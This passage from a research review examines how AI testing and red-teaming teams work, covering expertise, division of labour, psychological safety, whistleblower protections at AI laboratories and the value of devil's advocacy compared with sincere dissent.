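Members also need to know what each person is good at, so that they know whom to ask. Psychologists call this knowledge transactive memory, and the National Academies describe it as a feature of successful teams. Members can acquire it by training together or by being told. *Capture the Flag for Team Construction in Cybersecurity* (2022) tried a version of the second approach with students. An algorithm used their results in a hacking exercise to suggest roles, and the teams then discussed who was good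 at what. The researchers report that this helped students recognise each other's expertise and learn the course material. These results don't establish whether such teams find more faults.

### Experts who don't plan

A team needs to plan how to use its experts as well as recognise who they are. *Bringing in the Experts* (Woolley, Gerbasi and colleagues, 2008) compared four kinds of team on an analytic problem. The teams differed in whether they included members with expert-level ability in the kinds of thinking the problem required, and in whether they received help planning their work together.

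Good analysis took both expertise and joint planning. Having experts made teams do worse when they didn't plan together, so adding an expert to a struggling team may not help unless its members also plan together. The teams that planned were more likely to combine their information on the key parts of the problem, which seemed to explain why planning made expertise useful. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the main result, because the researchers controlled which teams got help with planning but not which teams combined their information.

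It isn't clear why expertise does harm, rather than just going to waste, when a team doesn't plan how to use it. One possibility is that the other members leave the hard part to the expert, who hasn't seen the information they have.

An AI testing team could easily make this mistake with a virologist. Suppose the testers collect 500 replies about growing pathogens and send them all to her the day before the report is due. She has time to read 40, and nobody has told her which came from the most promising attacks. If she had joined the planning, she could have named the few steps that stop amateurs, and the testers could have concentrated on those. The experiment probably applies better to this joint judgement than to attackers who work separately.

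### How security teams divide the work

Hackers in competitions often divide the work by specialty without being told to. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) describes teams that recruited people to cover particular categories, such as web security or cryptography. This reduced duplicate work and made each member responsible for something, and members said they didn't want to drag the team down. Some teams also had two people cover the same specialty. One competitor always wanted a team of five to include two people who could reverse-engineer programs and two who could handle web security and forensics.

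When an AI testing team assigns two specialists to the same type of harm, the work can continue if one is ill, and fewer facts are known to only one person. A manager can also use the overlap between the two specialists' lists of faults to estimate how many faults both have missed. A small team can't assign two people to every type of harm, so it makes sense to start with the most dangerous ones.

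These accounts show how competitors organise themselves and why they think it works. Researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory and other institutions studied whether well-organised teams score higher in the Mid-Atlantic Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect a computer network for two days. Their paper, *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition* (2018), covers the 2017 event, which had eight teams of eight.

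Each team of students defended the network of an invented company while a red team tried to break in. The students had to keep ten services running, such as the company's mail, and deal with urgent requests to write a policy or make a technical change. They lost points each time an attack succeeded. For example, a team lost 250 points if the red team stole a certain file from its mail server. A team could reduce the penalty for an attack by submitting a good enough report on it.

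An observer sat with each team and rated its teamwork on 13 items. The students reported their experience and the roles or skills they brought to the team. The researchers then checked which of these measures predicted each kind of score.

Good collaboration, more years of experience and a wider range of roles each predicted better scores for keeping services running when considered on its own. When the researchers analyzed all three together, only the range of roles still did. For reports of attacks, more experience and fewer roles predicted better scores. None of the three uniquely predicted how well a team held off the attackers, the score of most interest to readers concerned with red teaming.

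Eight teams are far too few to settle any of this. Each calculation estimated three effects and a baseline from eight scores. The estimated effect of the range of roles on the services score was 1.03, but the 95% interval ran from −0.15 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with no effect. The findings about reports of attacks are even less certain, because neither experience nor the range of roles was a strong predictor on its own. Their effects appeared only when these two closely related measures were in the same calculation, and could easily vanish with a few more teams.

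The measures were also hard to separate. The researchers had to drop leadership from the calculations because the other three measures accounted for about 95% of the variation in it. An observer who rated a team's communication highly nearly always rated its leadership highly too, so no statistical analysis of eight such teams can determine which of the two mattered.

Even the range of roles may not show that dividing the work helps. It counts what members said they could contribute, so a team could score highly just because it had more skilled people. The weakest group of teams in the study had many members who were still in training, while the group classed as expert had few or none. Expert teams didn't always do well, though. The study appears to number the teams from lowest overall score to highest, and one of the three expert teams was team 2, which would make it second from the bottom.

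The researchers had also studied the 2016 competition, using badges that recorded when team members were face to face. The two years' results are easiest to compare by task.

| Task | What went with better scores in 2016 | What went with better scores in 2017, with all measures considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping services running | Less face-to-face contact | A wider range of roles |
| Urgent requests | More face-to-face contact, good collaboration, leadership by consensus | None of the measures uniquely |
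| Reporting attacks | Less face-to-face contact, directive leadership | More experience, fewer roles |

In the 2016 results, teams with more contact did better on urgent requests, so the Army Research Laboratory's headline announcing them, *Cybersecurity teams that don't interact much perform best* (2018), is too broad. A plausible reading is that people can do familiar work quietly once they know their roles, but need to talk when something unexpected arrives. Norbou Buchler, one of the researchers, made the first of these points when he said that successful teams already know what to do and needn't discuss every detail.

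But problems may also cause teams to talk more. If a team's mail server goes down, its members will probably gather around one screen, and the badges would record a lot of contact while the team's score was falling. Reducing that contact wouldn't fix the server. The face-to-face measure also leaves out typed messages, so a team whose members message each other constantly could appear to communicate very little.

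La Fleur and colleagues (2021), in *Team Performance in a Series of Regional and National US Cybersecurity Defense Competitions*, extended this research to more events, including the national finals. They describe the effects of training and specialised roles as generalizable. The case for specialised roles therefore depends less on a single event in Maryland, but the evidence is still about defenders. Students who keep a company's services running have a list of things to protect and an immediate sign when one fails, while a team attacking a chatbot has neither. The idea most likely to apply to both is that the right amount of contact differs between tasks, so a single rule on contact for a whole testing team is probably a mistake.

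### Project Looking Glass

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the CIA ran a series of simulations called Project Looking Glass. In each one, a red team planned a terrorist attack and a blue team tried to work out the plan. The red teams were scientists and engineers who spent a day learning to think like terrorists. The blue teams came from intelligence, law enforcement and the military. They could watch videos of some of the red team's discussions, tap some of its messages, and request information from a third group that played the rest of the intelligence community.

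Hackman, one of the psychologists who studied the exercises, describes a three-day run in which the target was a coastal city with a naval base. The red team began by reviewing its purpose, listing what its members knew and whom they could call on, and then looking for ways to use those resources. The blue team's members introduced themselves by employer and job title, then weren't sure what to do next. As they grew worried, they asked for more and more data, until someone from the third group walked in and called them data junkies. The blue team worked out parts of the red team's plan but missed its main idea, which was to distract the emergency services with one attack and then launch a much worse one.

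*The Science of Teamwork in the Intelligence Community* (Ferringer, 2024) describes an exercise in which two blue teams sent out more than 150 requests for information. One team tracked its requests in a spreadsheet of over 20 pages but hardly discussed what the answers meant. An observer also noticed that a member who knew a great deal about one subject had withdrawn because nobody was asking him anything.

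In another case, the expert did speak up. A blue team was watching red team members send each other pictures, and a man from law enforcement dismissed them as pornography. A woman with a doctorate in computer science correctly suspected that the files contained hidden messages, but he told her to leave it to them. A list of members' skills might have helped this team, but only if the others believed it.

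The rules of the game also partly explain the red teams' success. A red team had to invent one good plan, and many possible plans would have worked. The blue team had to work out which plan the red team had chosen, using partial evidence that the red team knew the blue team was watching. Even a very well-run blue team would often have lost, so we can't tell from the results how much of the gap was due to teamwork.

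### Why the blue teams struggled

Woolley (2011), in *Playing Offense vs. Defense*, observed eight counterterrorism teams and argues that their task shaped how they behaved. Four were on offence and four on defence, according to CBS News' *To Manage Better, Think Like a Terrorist*. A team on offence can choose a narrow goal, so its members know which of their skills matter. A team on defence feels it must consider everything. It sees the problem as enormous, concentrates on following a thorough process, and looks outside the team for information because almost anything might be relevant. One member of an attacking team told the others that "trying to do everything is doing nothing." A defender reported becoming less confident with more reading.

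A rival explanation is that the teams contained different people. The red team's members had similar scientific training and had just spent a day forming a shared identity. The blue team's members came from agencies with a history of mistrust, and some arrived with low opinions of one another. They might still have quarrelled if they had been on offence. Hackman treats the advantage of offence as one of four possible explanations, alongside the stereotypes, the red teams' better use of expertise and their better choice of strategy.

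Accounts of who was on the teams don't quite agree. Ferringer calls the two sides similarly skilled, and CBS News reports that all eight of the teams Woolley observed came from intelligence agencies. Hackman says that red team members generally came from universities, industry and national laboratories. If Hackman is right about these teams, observation alone can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the people. Woolley was also using the eight teams to develop a theory, not to test one.

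Woolley, Bear and colleagues (2013) later tested this in two experiments, reported in *The effects of team strategic orientation on team process and information search*. They led some teams to approach a decision offensively and others defensively. The first experiment gave 80 teams a hidden profile, a problem in which members must combine what each knows. Defensive teams saw the problem as broader, paid more attention to process and searched more widely for information. The second experiment, with 92 teams and a different decision, produced the same results.

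The orientation of the task can change how a team behaves, even without any rivalry between the CIA and the FBI. The experiments can't show how much of the blue teams' trouble came from the task's orientation and how much came from the people involved, though the stereotypes probably did some damage.

In the experiments, teams on offence did better when the crucial information was already inside the team, while teams on defence did better when it had to come from outside. The 150 requests for information therefore made sense in themselves, because a blue team needed outside facts about its opponents. The mistake was to keep collecting facts while ignoring the people who could have interpreted them.

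### Attackers and evaluators in AI testing

A tester needs only one example to show that a model can fail, but an evaluator who has to say how dangerous a model could be needs to consider every route to harm, since overlooking one could make the conclusion wrong.

Suppose there are ten possible routes to some harm. If an attacker tries all ten, and each independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. An evaluator has to judge all ten correctly. If they get each one right 90% of the time, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9^10, or 35%, and that assumes someone has thought of all ten.

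Job titles don't determine whether a team's task is offensive or defensive. An evaluator who only has to test whether a model can complete one specified hacking exercise has a narrow goal, much like an attacker's. A red team that has failed to break a model for three weeks may have to report on how safe it is, which makes its task defensive. It then needs to ask which attacks nobody has tried and who outside the team might know of others. In the second experiment by Woolley and colleagues, teams that switched from offence to defence changed how they searched for information more readily than teams that switched the other way. This is a reason for a team that must do both jobs to attack first and widen its search afterwards, though making a decision in a laboratory is very different from a month of testing.

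Hackman suggests two ways to make a defensive task more manageable. The team can turn it into an offensive task by asking what it would do with its opponents' skills and resources. It can also use what it knows about those opponents to rule out most possibilities before collecting any data. An AI evaluator could do both with a threat model. If the threat is an amateur with a laptop and a few hundred dollars, the team can set aside attacks that need a state laboratory and spend its time on the steps where the amateur would get stuck.

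The team may wrongly rule out a real threat. Some blue team members couldn't believe that such an odd group of people was a serious threat, and a plan based on that belief would have excluded the real attack. CBS News reports that the attacking teams saw their opponents as weak, which could make them overconfident. The article recommends splitting a team in half, with one half taking the attacker's view and the other the defender's. For AI testing, the defending half could list what the threat model leaves out and ask outsiders what is missing from that list.

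## Psychological safety

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can admit an error, ask a question or object without being punished or humiliated. The computer scientist in Project Looking Glass was in the opposite position. Her teammate dismissed her correct suspicion, which gave her good reason to keep the next one to herself.

### How psychologists measure it

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) introduced the questionnaire that most later studies use. Members rate how well each of seven statements describes their team. One is "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Another is "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you," and agreeing with it lowers the score. Wendy Hirsch's online guide, *What is psychological safety*, lists others about raising tough issues and asking teammates for help.

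A team's score is the average of its members' answers. That average describes a shared belief only if the members roughly agree, so Edmondson checked how much of the variation in answers was between teams rather than within them. The figure was about 39% for psychological safety, compared with 3% for how motivated people felt. Psychological safety therefore looks like a feature of teams, while motivation mostly differs from person to person. Members of a particular testing team can still disagree. If four senior testers give the highest marks and four juniors give the lowest, the team's score falls in the middle even though no one answered that way.

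Some AI testing teams have only two or three members, too few for anyone to be sure that their survey answers are anonymous. The person most afraid of the others has the most reason to write that all is well, so the results are hard to trust. Scores may also go out of date quickly. *Psychological Safety*, a meta-analysis by Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), cites a study in which people's ratings six weeks apart correlated at only 0.27.

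### Trust, cohesion, comfort and low standards

Trust is the concept closest to psychological safety. A tester who trusts his colleagues gives them the benefit of the doubt, for example by using their results without rerunning the tests. He has psychological safety if he expects them to give him the benefit of the doubt when one of his own tests turns out to be broken. A new recruit may have trust without psychological safety if he relies on his colleagues' work but dreads making a mistake in front of them.

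Psychological safety and trust are defined differently but are harder to separate in data. Edmondson acknowledged that her results could not conclusively distinguish them. In Morrissette's *Team trust and team performance*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies, trust correlated with performance at 0.34, or 0.40 after correction for measurement error. Frazier and colleagues' figures for psychological safety are lower, at 0.24 and 0.29. The two meta-analyses pooled different studies, so this doesn't show that trust matters more, but some of the benefit attributed to psychological safety may come from trust.

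Cohesion, or members' attachment to the group, can work against psychological safety. If four friends agree that a model is safe and one begins to doubt it, she risks a friendship by saying so. Edmondson points out that close groups can become less willing to disagree.

Psychological safety is different from comfort. A meeting in which testers criticise each other's methods may be unpleasant for everyone, yet it is psychologically safe if nobody suffers for what they said. Psychological safety is also compatible with high standards. A tester who has mislabelled 200 replies should be able to admit it without being humiliated, and should still have to relabel them.

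Psychological safety may do little good without high standards. The Psych Safety website's *When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations?* summarises a study that followed 545 New York City schools for three years. On its own, higher psychological safety was associated with a lower chance of meeting the federal performance target, while a stronger sense of accountability among teachers was associated with a higher chance. Schools with relatively low safety and relatively high accountability had the best results over time. However, even the low-safety schools were not very unsafe in absolute terms, so the study doesn't show that frightened teachers teach better.

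### The argument for testing teams

The case for building psychological safety in an AI testing team rests on four premises:

1. People in psychologically safe teams speak up more.
2. When people speak up, their team learns.
3. Teams that learn perform better.
4. All of this holds for a team whose job is to find faults in someone else's system.

Each premise could be true without the next. A team might talk constantly and learn nothing, or learn a lot that doesn't affect its results.

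### Speaking up

Frazier and colleagues pooled 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. Among individuals, psychological safety correlated at ρ = 0.31 with voice, which means suggesting improvements to how things are done. Among teams, it correlated at ρ = 0.50 with sharing information. At that strength, a team with above-median psychological safety has a 67% chance of sharing more information than the median team.

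These figures probably overstate how strongly psychological safety is related to outcomes. Only 13% of the correlations that Frazier and colleagues collected used different sources for the two measures, such as an employee rating psychological safety and a supervisor rating the outcome. In most of the rest, the same people rated both.

More sharing wouldn't fully solve the problem of facts that only one tester knows, so even a psychologically safe team needs its testers to write down their worrying results before they meet.

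### The hospital study

The most useful evidence on speaking up came from a study published in 1996, in which Edmondson compared eight units in two teaching hospitals. She expected the better-led units to make fewer mistakes with drugs. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* reports that trained investigators looked for errors over six months by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. The rate of harmful or potentially harmful errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Instead of fewer errors, units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74.

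Good managers may somehow cause mistakes, or their staff may hide fewer of them. To help decide which, Edmondson separated the errors by how the investigators had learned of them. Errors known only because somebody volunteered them correlated at 0.79 with coaching. For errors that also showed up in the charts, where staff could less easily hide them, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit clearly out of place.

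This is good evidence that openness affects how many errors come to light, though eight units is a very small sample. The study can't show that the open units actually made fewer errors. The survey item on whether a unit holds mistakes against people had a weaker correlation with detected errors (0.44), which was not significant.

AI testing teams sometimes mislabel replies, break test environments or forget to switch a filter on. Suppose team A makes 20 such errors in a quarter and logs 80% of them, while team B makes 40 and logs 25%. The logs show 16 errors for A and 10 for B, so B looks more careful although it made twice as many errors. If the manager then praises B, team A learns to log fewer of its errors.

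An outside check can correct this, as the charts partly did in the hospitals. Suppose an auditor rechecks a random half of each team's work. She finds ten errors in A's half, eight of which A had logged. A therefore seems to log about 80% of its errors, so its 16 entries suggest a total of 20. She finds 20 errors in B's half, of which B had logged only five. B logs about 25%, so its ten entries suggest a total of 40. Like other estimates based on overlap, these totals will be too low if the auditor tends to miss the same errors that the testers hide.

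The study is less informative about a red team's main measure, the number of faults it finds in a model, because the nurses were reporting their own mistakes. But fear could affect that number too, since a tester who worries about looking foolish may keep quiet about a strange result she can't yet reproduce. If findings rise after a new manager arrives, the testers may have become less afraid rather than more skilled, and more of their findings may be false alarms.

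### From speaking up to learning

Edmondson's 1999 study covered 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer, including sales, production and product development teams. She surveyed 427 team members and 135 outside managers who received the teams' work. Both groups reported how often the teams engaged in learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback, asking for help, discussing errors and experimenting. Psychological safety correlated at 0.80 with members' reports of learning behaviour and at 0.60 with the outside managers' reports.

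For example, one product development team tried many designs quickly and asked more than a hundred customers for their views. Another perfected one solution at a time before getting feedback, and its members said they went down "blind alleys" and wasted time.

Other studies have found the same link, though usually a weaker one. Frazier and colleagues put the correlation between psychological safety and learning behaviour at ρ = 0.52 across 21 samples of teams. But these studies count discussing errors and asking for help as learning, and both are forms of speaking up, so part of the link between speaking up and learning is true by definition. A stricter test would measure whether a team knew more at the end of the month than at the beginning. For red teamers, researchers could check whether someone's new attack appeared in colleagues' tests the following week, or whether the team repeated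 a scoring mistake that one member had already found.

### From learning to performance

In the furniture company, teams that reported more learning behaviour received better performance ratings from the outside managers (r = 0.52). Psychological safety also correlated with those ratings (r = 0.47). When Edmondson analysed both together, only learning behaviour remained statistically significant. This fits the idea that safety improves performance by encouraging learning behaviour.

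The result could have other explanations, because Edmondson measured everything at about the same time. A team whose customers are pleased has less to fear from discussing its mistakes, so good performance may create psychological safety. The outside managers also had trouble telling learning from performance. Their ratings of the two correlated at 0.81, so Edmondson avoided relying on the link between them.

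*When feeling safe isn't enough* (Sanner and Bunderson, 2015) pooled 51 studies of psychological safety, learning and performance. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, safety correlated at 0.58 with learning, and learning at 0.39 with performance. If safety affected performance only through learning, safety and performance should correlate at about 0.23 (0.58 × 0.39), but the pooled correlation was 0.32. Safety may also help in other ways, or something else, such as a good manager, may raise both safety and performance. The comparison is rough because the 0.39 comes from only 11 studies.

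Frazier and colleagues found a similar correlation between psychological safety and team performance (ρ = 0.29 across 33 samples). This equals the lower of the two estimates for members' average general ability, and it means psychological safety accounts for about 8% of the variation in performance.

In studies of individuals, the correlation between psychological safety and performance was 0.40 when somebody rated the person's performance and 0.07 when researchers used an objective measure, such as course results. It was also 0.54 in published studies and 0.19 in unpublished ones, which suggests that weak results often went unpublished. Frazier and colleagues found no significant difference of either kind among teams, but they had fewer team studies to compare. Until AI laboratories have an accepted way to score a testing team, they will mostly rely on ratings, which have shown a stronger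 correlation with psychological safety than objective measures have.

The research as a whole also provides weak evidence about cause and effect. *Psychological safety* (Capezio, Barends and colleagues, 2024), a review for the British professional body for human resources, assessed 89 studies. Most were one-time surveys, and only eight earned one of the review's higher grades.

### What Google published

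Many managers know about psychological safety from Project Aristotle, Google's study of its own teams. In a 2015 post, *The five keys to a successful Google team*, Google called psychological safety "far and away the most important" team dynamic (quoted in Center for Creative Leadership [CCL], 2022). According to excerpts from the post, Google conducted more than 200 interviews and looked at over 250 attributes of more than 180 teams. The other leading factors included whether members could count on each other and whether goals and roles were clear.

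Google describes the project in its own guide, *Understand team effectiveness* (2015). According to a copy at FE News, Google ran over 35 statistical models and looked for factors that affected several measures of effectiveness and appeared in different kinds of team. Looking for this consistency helps rule out chance results, because about 12 of 250 attributes would pass the usual 5% significance test even if none had any real effect.

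Google published the ranking but not the data or the size of each effect, so readers can't tell how far psychological safety was ahead of dependability, or whether its effect was larger than the modest correlations in other research. Google also reported that who was on a team mattered less than how the team worked together. That may be true at Google because the company had already chosen its staff for ability, so its teams differed less in ability. The finding therefore doesn't establish that a laboratory can hire weaker testers and make up for it with psychological safety.

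### Finding faults in someone else's system

None of these studies examined teams that attack AI systems, so the most relevant results are those for the most similar teams. Sanner and Bunderson compared jobs by how complex they were, how much creativity they required and how much people had to make sense of unclear situations. Psychological safety correlated with performance at 0.36 to 0.40 in jobs above the median on these features, and at 0.15 to 0.27 in jobs below it.

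Inventing an attack takes creativity, and working out why a model behaved strangely takes a lot of sense-making, so this evidence suggests that psychological safety should matter more to a red team than to an average team. Some of the work is more routine, such as running the same 500 prompts on each new version of a model. The comparison rests on a few dozen studies that also differed in other ways, so it gives reason to expect a stronger effect but does not measure one.

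Software developers' work is closer to AI testing than furniture makers' work is. In a 2018 study, Per Lenberg and Robert Feldt surveyed 217 people in 38 software teams. Psychological safety and clear norms, meaning that members knew what they expected of each other, both predicted how well people thought their team performed, but clear norms were the stronger predictor. A testing team might therefore gain at least as much from agreeing on what counts as a finding and when to report it as from making everyone feel safe. Because members rated their own teams, the study is weak evidence about the quality of their software.

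Testers differ from all these groups because reporting a jailbreak exposes the people who built the model, whereas a nurse who reports her own drug error exposes herself. Capezio and colleagues list a survey in which psychological safety correlated at 0.36 with reporting incidents people were involved in, but only at 0.22 with reporting incidents they had just observed. Reporting a model's faults is more like reporting an observed incident. This is only one survey, but the result makes sense because people have less to fear from their own team when someone else is at fault.

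Psychological safety probably matters most when testers have to admit their own mistakes. A tester may discover that a jailbreak she announced was a scoring error, or that she forgot to test long conversations, which weakens the team's null result. If she stays silent in either case, the report will contain a false statement. Psychological safety therefore matters more for making null results believable than for finding individual attacks, since one good attacker can succeed even on a team whose members are afraid to speak up.

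Too much psychological safety might harm the routine part of the work. In five studies across different settings, Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023), in *The limits of psychological safety*, found that moderate psychological safety went with better performance of assigned duties, but that performance declined at high levels. A sense of collective accountability reduced the decline. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The downside of psychological safety in the workplace*, Peter Cappelli gives the example of a nurse who tries a different way of administering medicine when patients need her to follow the protocol. A tester who rewrites prompts halfway through a planned comparison of two models would cause a similar problem, because nobody could tell whether the models or the prompts caused a difference in the results.

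Critics doubt that the decline is real. Psych Safety's *The Limits of Psychological Safety* objects that the paper treats nursing as routine work, and that the downturns are very small, rest on sparse data and conflict with some of the paper's own statistical models. The website promotes psychological safety, so it has a reason to look for flaws, but the flaws it identifies are serious. It seems unwise for a laboratory to make testers more anxious based on this paper. A written protocol, and a rule that testers record any departure from it, would deal with the rewritten prompts without frightening them.

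Psychological safety can also make it easier for teams to misbehave. Frazier and colleagues cite an experiment by Pearsall and Ellis (2011), in which teams with a utilitarian view of ethics were more likely to cheat when psychological safety was high. Team members take less of a risk in suggesting a small deception if nobody will think worse of them. Testers who are all sure that a model is dangerous, or all sure that it is harmless, might similarly feel free to drop a few inconvenient results. Having an outsider check the full log would protect against this better than relying on the team's goodwill.

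### A team that fears its executives

Suppose the testers on a team talk freely among themselves and agree that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens and that their tests have covered too little. But the release is two weeks away, the last person to recommend a delay lost his project, and the report that reaches the executives mentions "some areas for further study." This team could still get a perfect score on Edmondson's questionnaire, because the statements are only about "this team."

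One of Edmondson's own cases comes close to this. Some members of a product development team that pursued ideas that led nowhere didn't want to question their assignment because they worried that management would reprimand them. Their fear came from outside the team, so better manners among teammates would not have removed it.

Getting a team to pass doubts on to executives can matter more than making its members feel safer raising them with each other. Suppose a tester who has a serious doubt tells her teammates 90% of the time, and the team passes such doubts on to the executives 30% of the time. The executives hear 27% of her doubts. If the team became so safe that she always told her teammates, the executives would still hear only 30%. If the team instead passed on 60% of the doubts it heard, the executives would hear 54%.

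Psychological safety and reporting to superiors tend to go together. Capezio and colleagues list two surveys in which psychological safety correlated at 0.36 and 0.37 with internal whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing to someone in the organisation. But with correlations of that size, many teams could still feel safe speaking up among themselves and not report problems outside the team.

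| What the tester risks | Who can impose the loss | What could reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment or rejection | Teammates | How the team treats mistakes and objections |
| A promotion, a project or a job | Managers and executives | Anonymous reporting and rules against retaliation |
| Shares already earned | The company, through its contracts | Contracts that don't tie shares to silence |
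| A lawsuit | The company, through confidentiality agreements | A law that overrides those agreements |

A team leader can do a lot to make speaking up less embarrassing, but can do almost nothing to protect people from a lawsuit. A workshop on psychological safety therefore addresses the smaller risk if the laboratory's contracts still threaten people with legal action for speaking up.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

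In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. People who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, declined to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company then told former employees that it would not enforce the provision.

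Altman's point about enforcement is weaker than it sounds, because a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out, and never has to be if everyone obeys. If an employee thinks there is only a 5% chance that criticism will cost him $2 million in shares, his expected loss is still $100,000, and he may reasonably care more about the worst case than the average. The agreements applied to people who had left, so they needn't have changed how testers talked to each other at work. But a tester who resigned over a safety problem and explained why in public risked losing shares.

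In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws are not enough, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many of the dangers they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid people from criticizing them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

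Seven people signed by name, and six of them had left the company they were criticising. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Four people are too few to show how OpenAI's staff felt in general, but these four evidently saw a risk in putting their names to a request for protection.

### Whistleblower protection in 2026

Some of what the letter asked for is now law in California. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many internal testers. If these employees have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, their employer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with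 authority over them, or retaliate against them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The Act does not cover some difficult cases. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A tester who finds that the team's reassuring result came from a broken scorer may have no evidence of such a danger. The Act might still protect her if the company had used that result to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, since it forbids such statements and covers reports of violations. It does not protect her if she goes to a newspaper. The Act also refers to employees, so testers who are contractors or work for an outside organisation appear not to be covered.

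European law is broader in some respects. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and under certain conditions people who go public. But it applies to breaches of the law, so it may offer little help to a tester who thinks a lawful release is reckless.

There is still little public evidence of how often AI workers use these protections. Starting in 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised summaries of the reports he receives. The number of reports will be hard to interpret for the same reason as the number of drug errors recorded in Edmondson's hospitals. If a laboratory's staff file no reports, they may have seen nothing dangerous, or they may not trust the law to protect them.

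## Assigned criticism and sincere dissent

A laboratory that wants objections can make raising them part of someone's job, as it does whenever it sets up a red team, instead of waiting until somebody feels safe enough to object. But colleagues may take a critic less seriously when they know she is paid to disagree.

In 1587 the Catholic Church created the job of devil's advocate, whose holder argued against each candidate for sainthood, as the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The term devil's advocacy now covers any case where someone argues against a proposal because that is their assigned role, whatever they believe. Sincere dissent is open disagreement by someone who thinks the prevailing view is wrong. The two can overlap, as when a manager asks a tester to argue that a model is dangerous and she already privately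 believes it is.

### A devil's advocate compared with no critic

Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on devil's advocacy in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. This research usually compared devil's advocacy with an expert's recommended plan that nobody challenged. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that devil's advocacy led to better results than this approach, as did dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose an alternative.

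The benefit may have come from setting aside time to hear the case against a plan, rather than from the disagreement itself. If so, another way of organising the discussion, such as a checklist of possible flaws, might work just as well.

In the experiment described in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but their members also had more personal conflict. The paper recommends using a devil's advocate only in teams already used to constructive criticism.

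### A devil's advocate compared with a sincere dissenter

Nemeth and her colleagues tested devil's advocates more stringently by comparing them with sincere dissenters who made the same arguments. In the first experiment, four people sat at a partitioned table and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. They chose among eight ranges, from $75,000 or less to over $525,000, and everyone started below $150,000.

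Each participant saw scripted messages from the other three. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, sincerely wanted a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of their original position, as if to convince themselves they were right. The experiment measured how participants thought, but it couldn't measure how well they decided because there is no correct award for pain and suffering.

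The second experiment, published in 2001, counted solutions to a management problem. In every group, an accomplice of the researchers typed the same comments over eight rounds. In one version she was a sincere dissenter. In three others the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. In one of these three, the rest of the group knew she believed what she was arguing, in another they knew she didn't, and in the third they didn't know what she believed.

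People who had faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate had indistinguishable effects. The benefit disappeared when the accomplice had been asked to make her arguments, even when everyone knew she believed them.

Nemeth argues that people have less reason to engage with someone who is playing a part, because they can't change that person's mind. She has the same doubt about red teaming, which she calls a "pumped-up version" of devil's advocacy. If she is right, much of AI laboratories' safety work relies on a weaker form of disagreement than sincere dissent.

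These results are consistent with Schwenk's, because a devil's advocate can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one. They are more relevant to choosing which attacks to try than to judging whether a reported failure is real, because a longer list of ideas helps with the first but doesn't settle the second.

In these experiments, using the same script for sincere and assigned critics isolates the effect of motive, but it removes most of what would differ between them in practice. For example, a sincere dissenter might keep working on her argument after the meeting, and a paid critic might have three weeks and a budget to collect evidence.

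The first experiment also couldn't detect one possible benefit of an assigned critic. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so a single challenger frees other people to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong. A devil's advocate might do this too, but each participant's companions were scripts, so there were no other people in the group whom the critic could influence.

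### Groups whose members really disagreed

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three people initially favoured the same option, while in others one disagreed with the other two. The researchers had some groups use devil's advocacy, then measured whether each group looked mainly for information that supported its favourite option.

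Real disagreement prevented this bias better than devil's advocacy did. Reduced confidence seemed to explain part of the effect, presumably because people become less sure of their view when a colleague actually holds a different one. A testing team that is certain a model is safe might similarly ask for one more benchmark that it expects the model to pass. However, the experiment measured only what people looked for, so it doesn't show whether they chose well.

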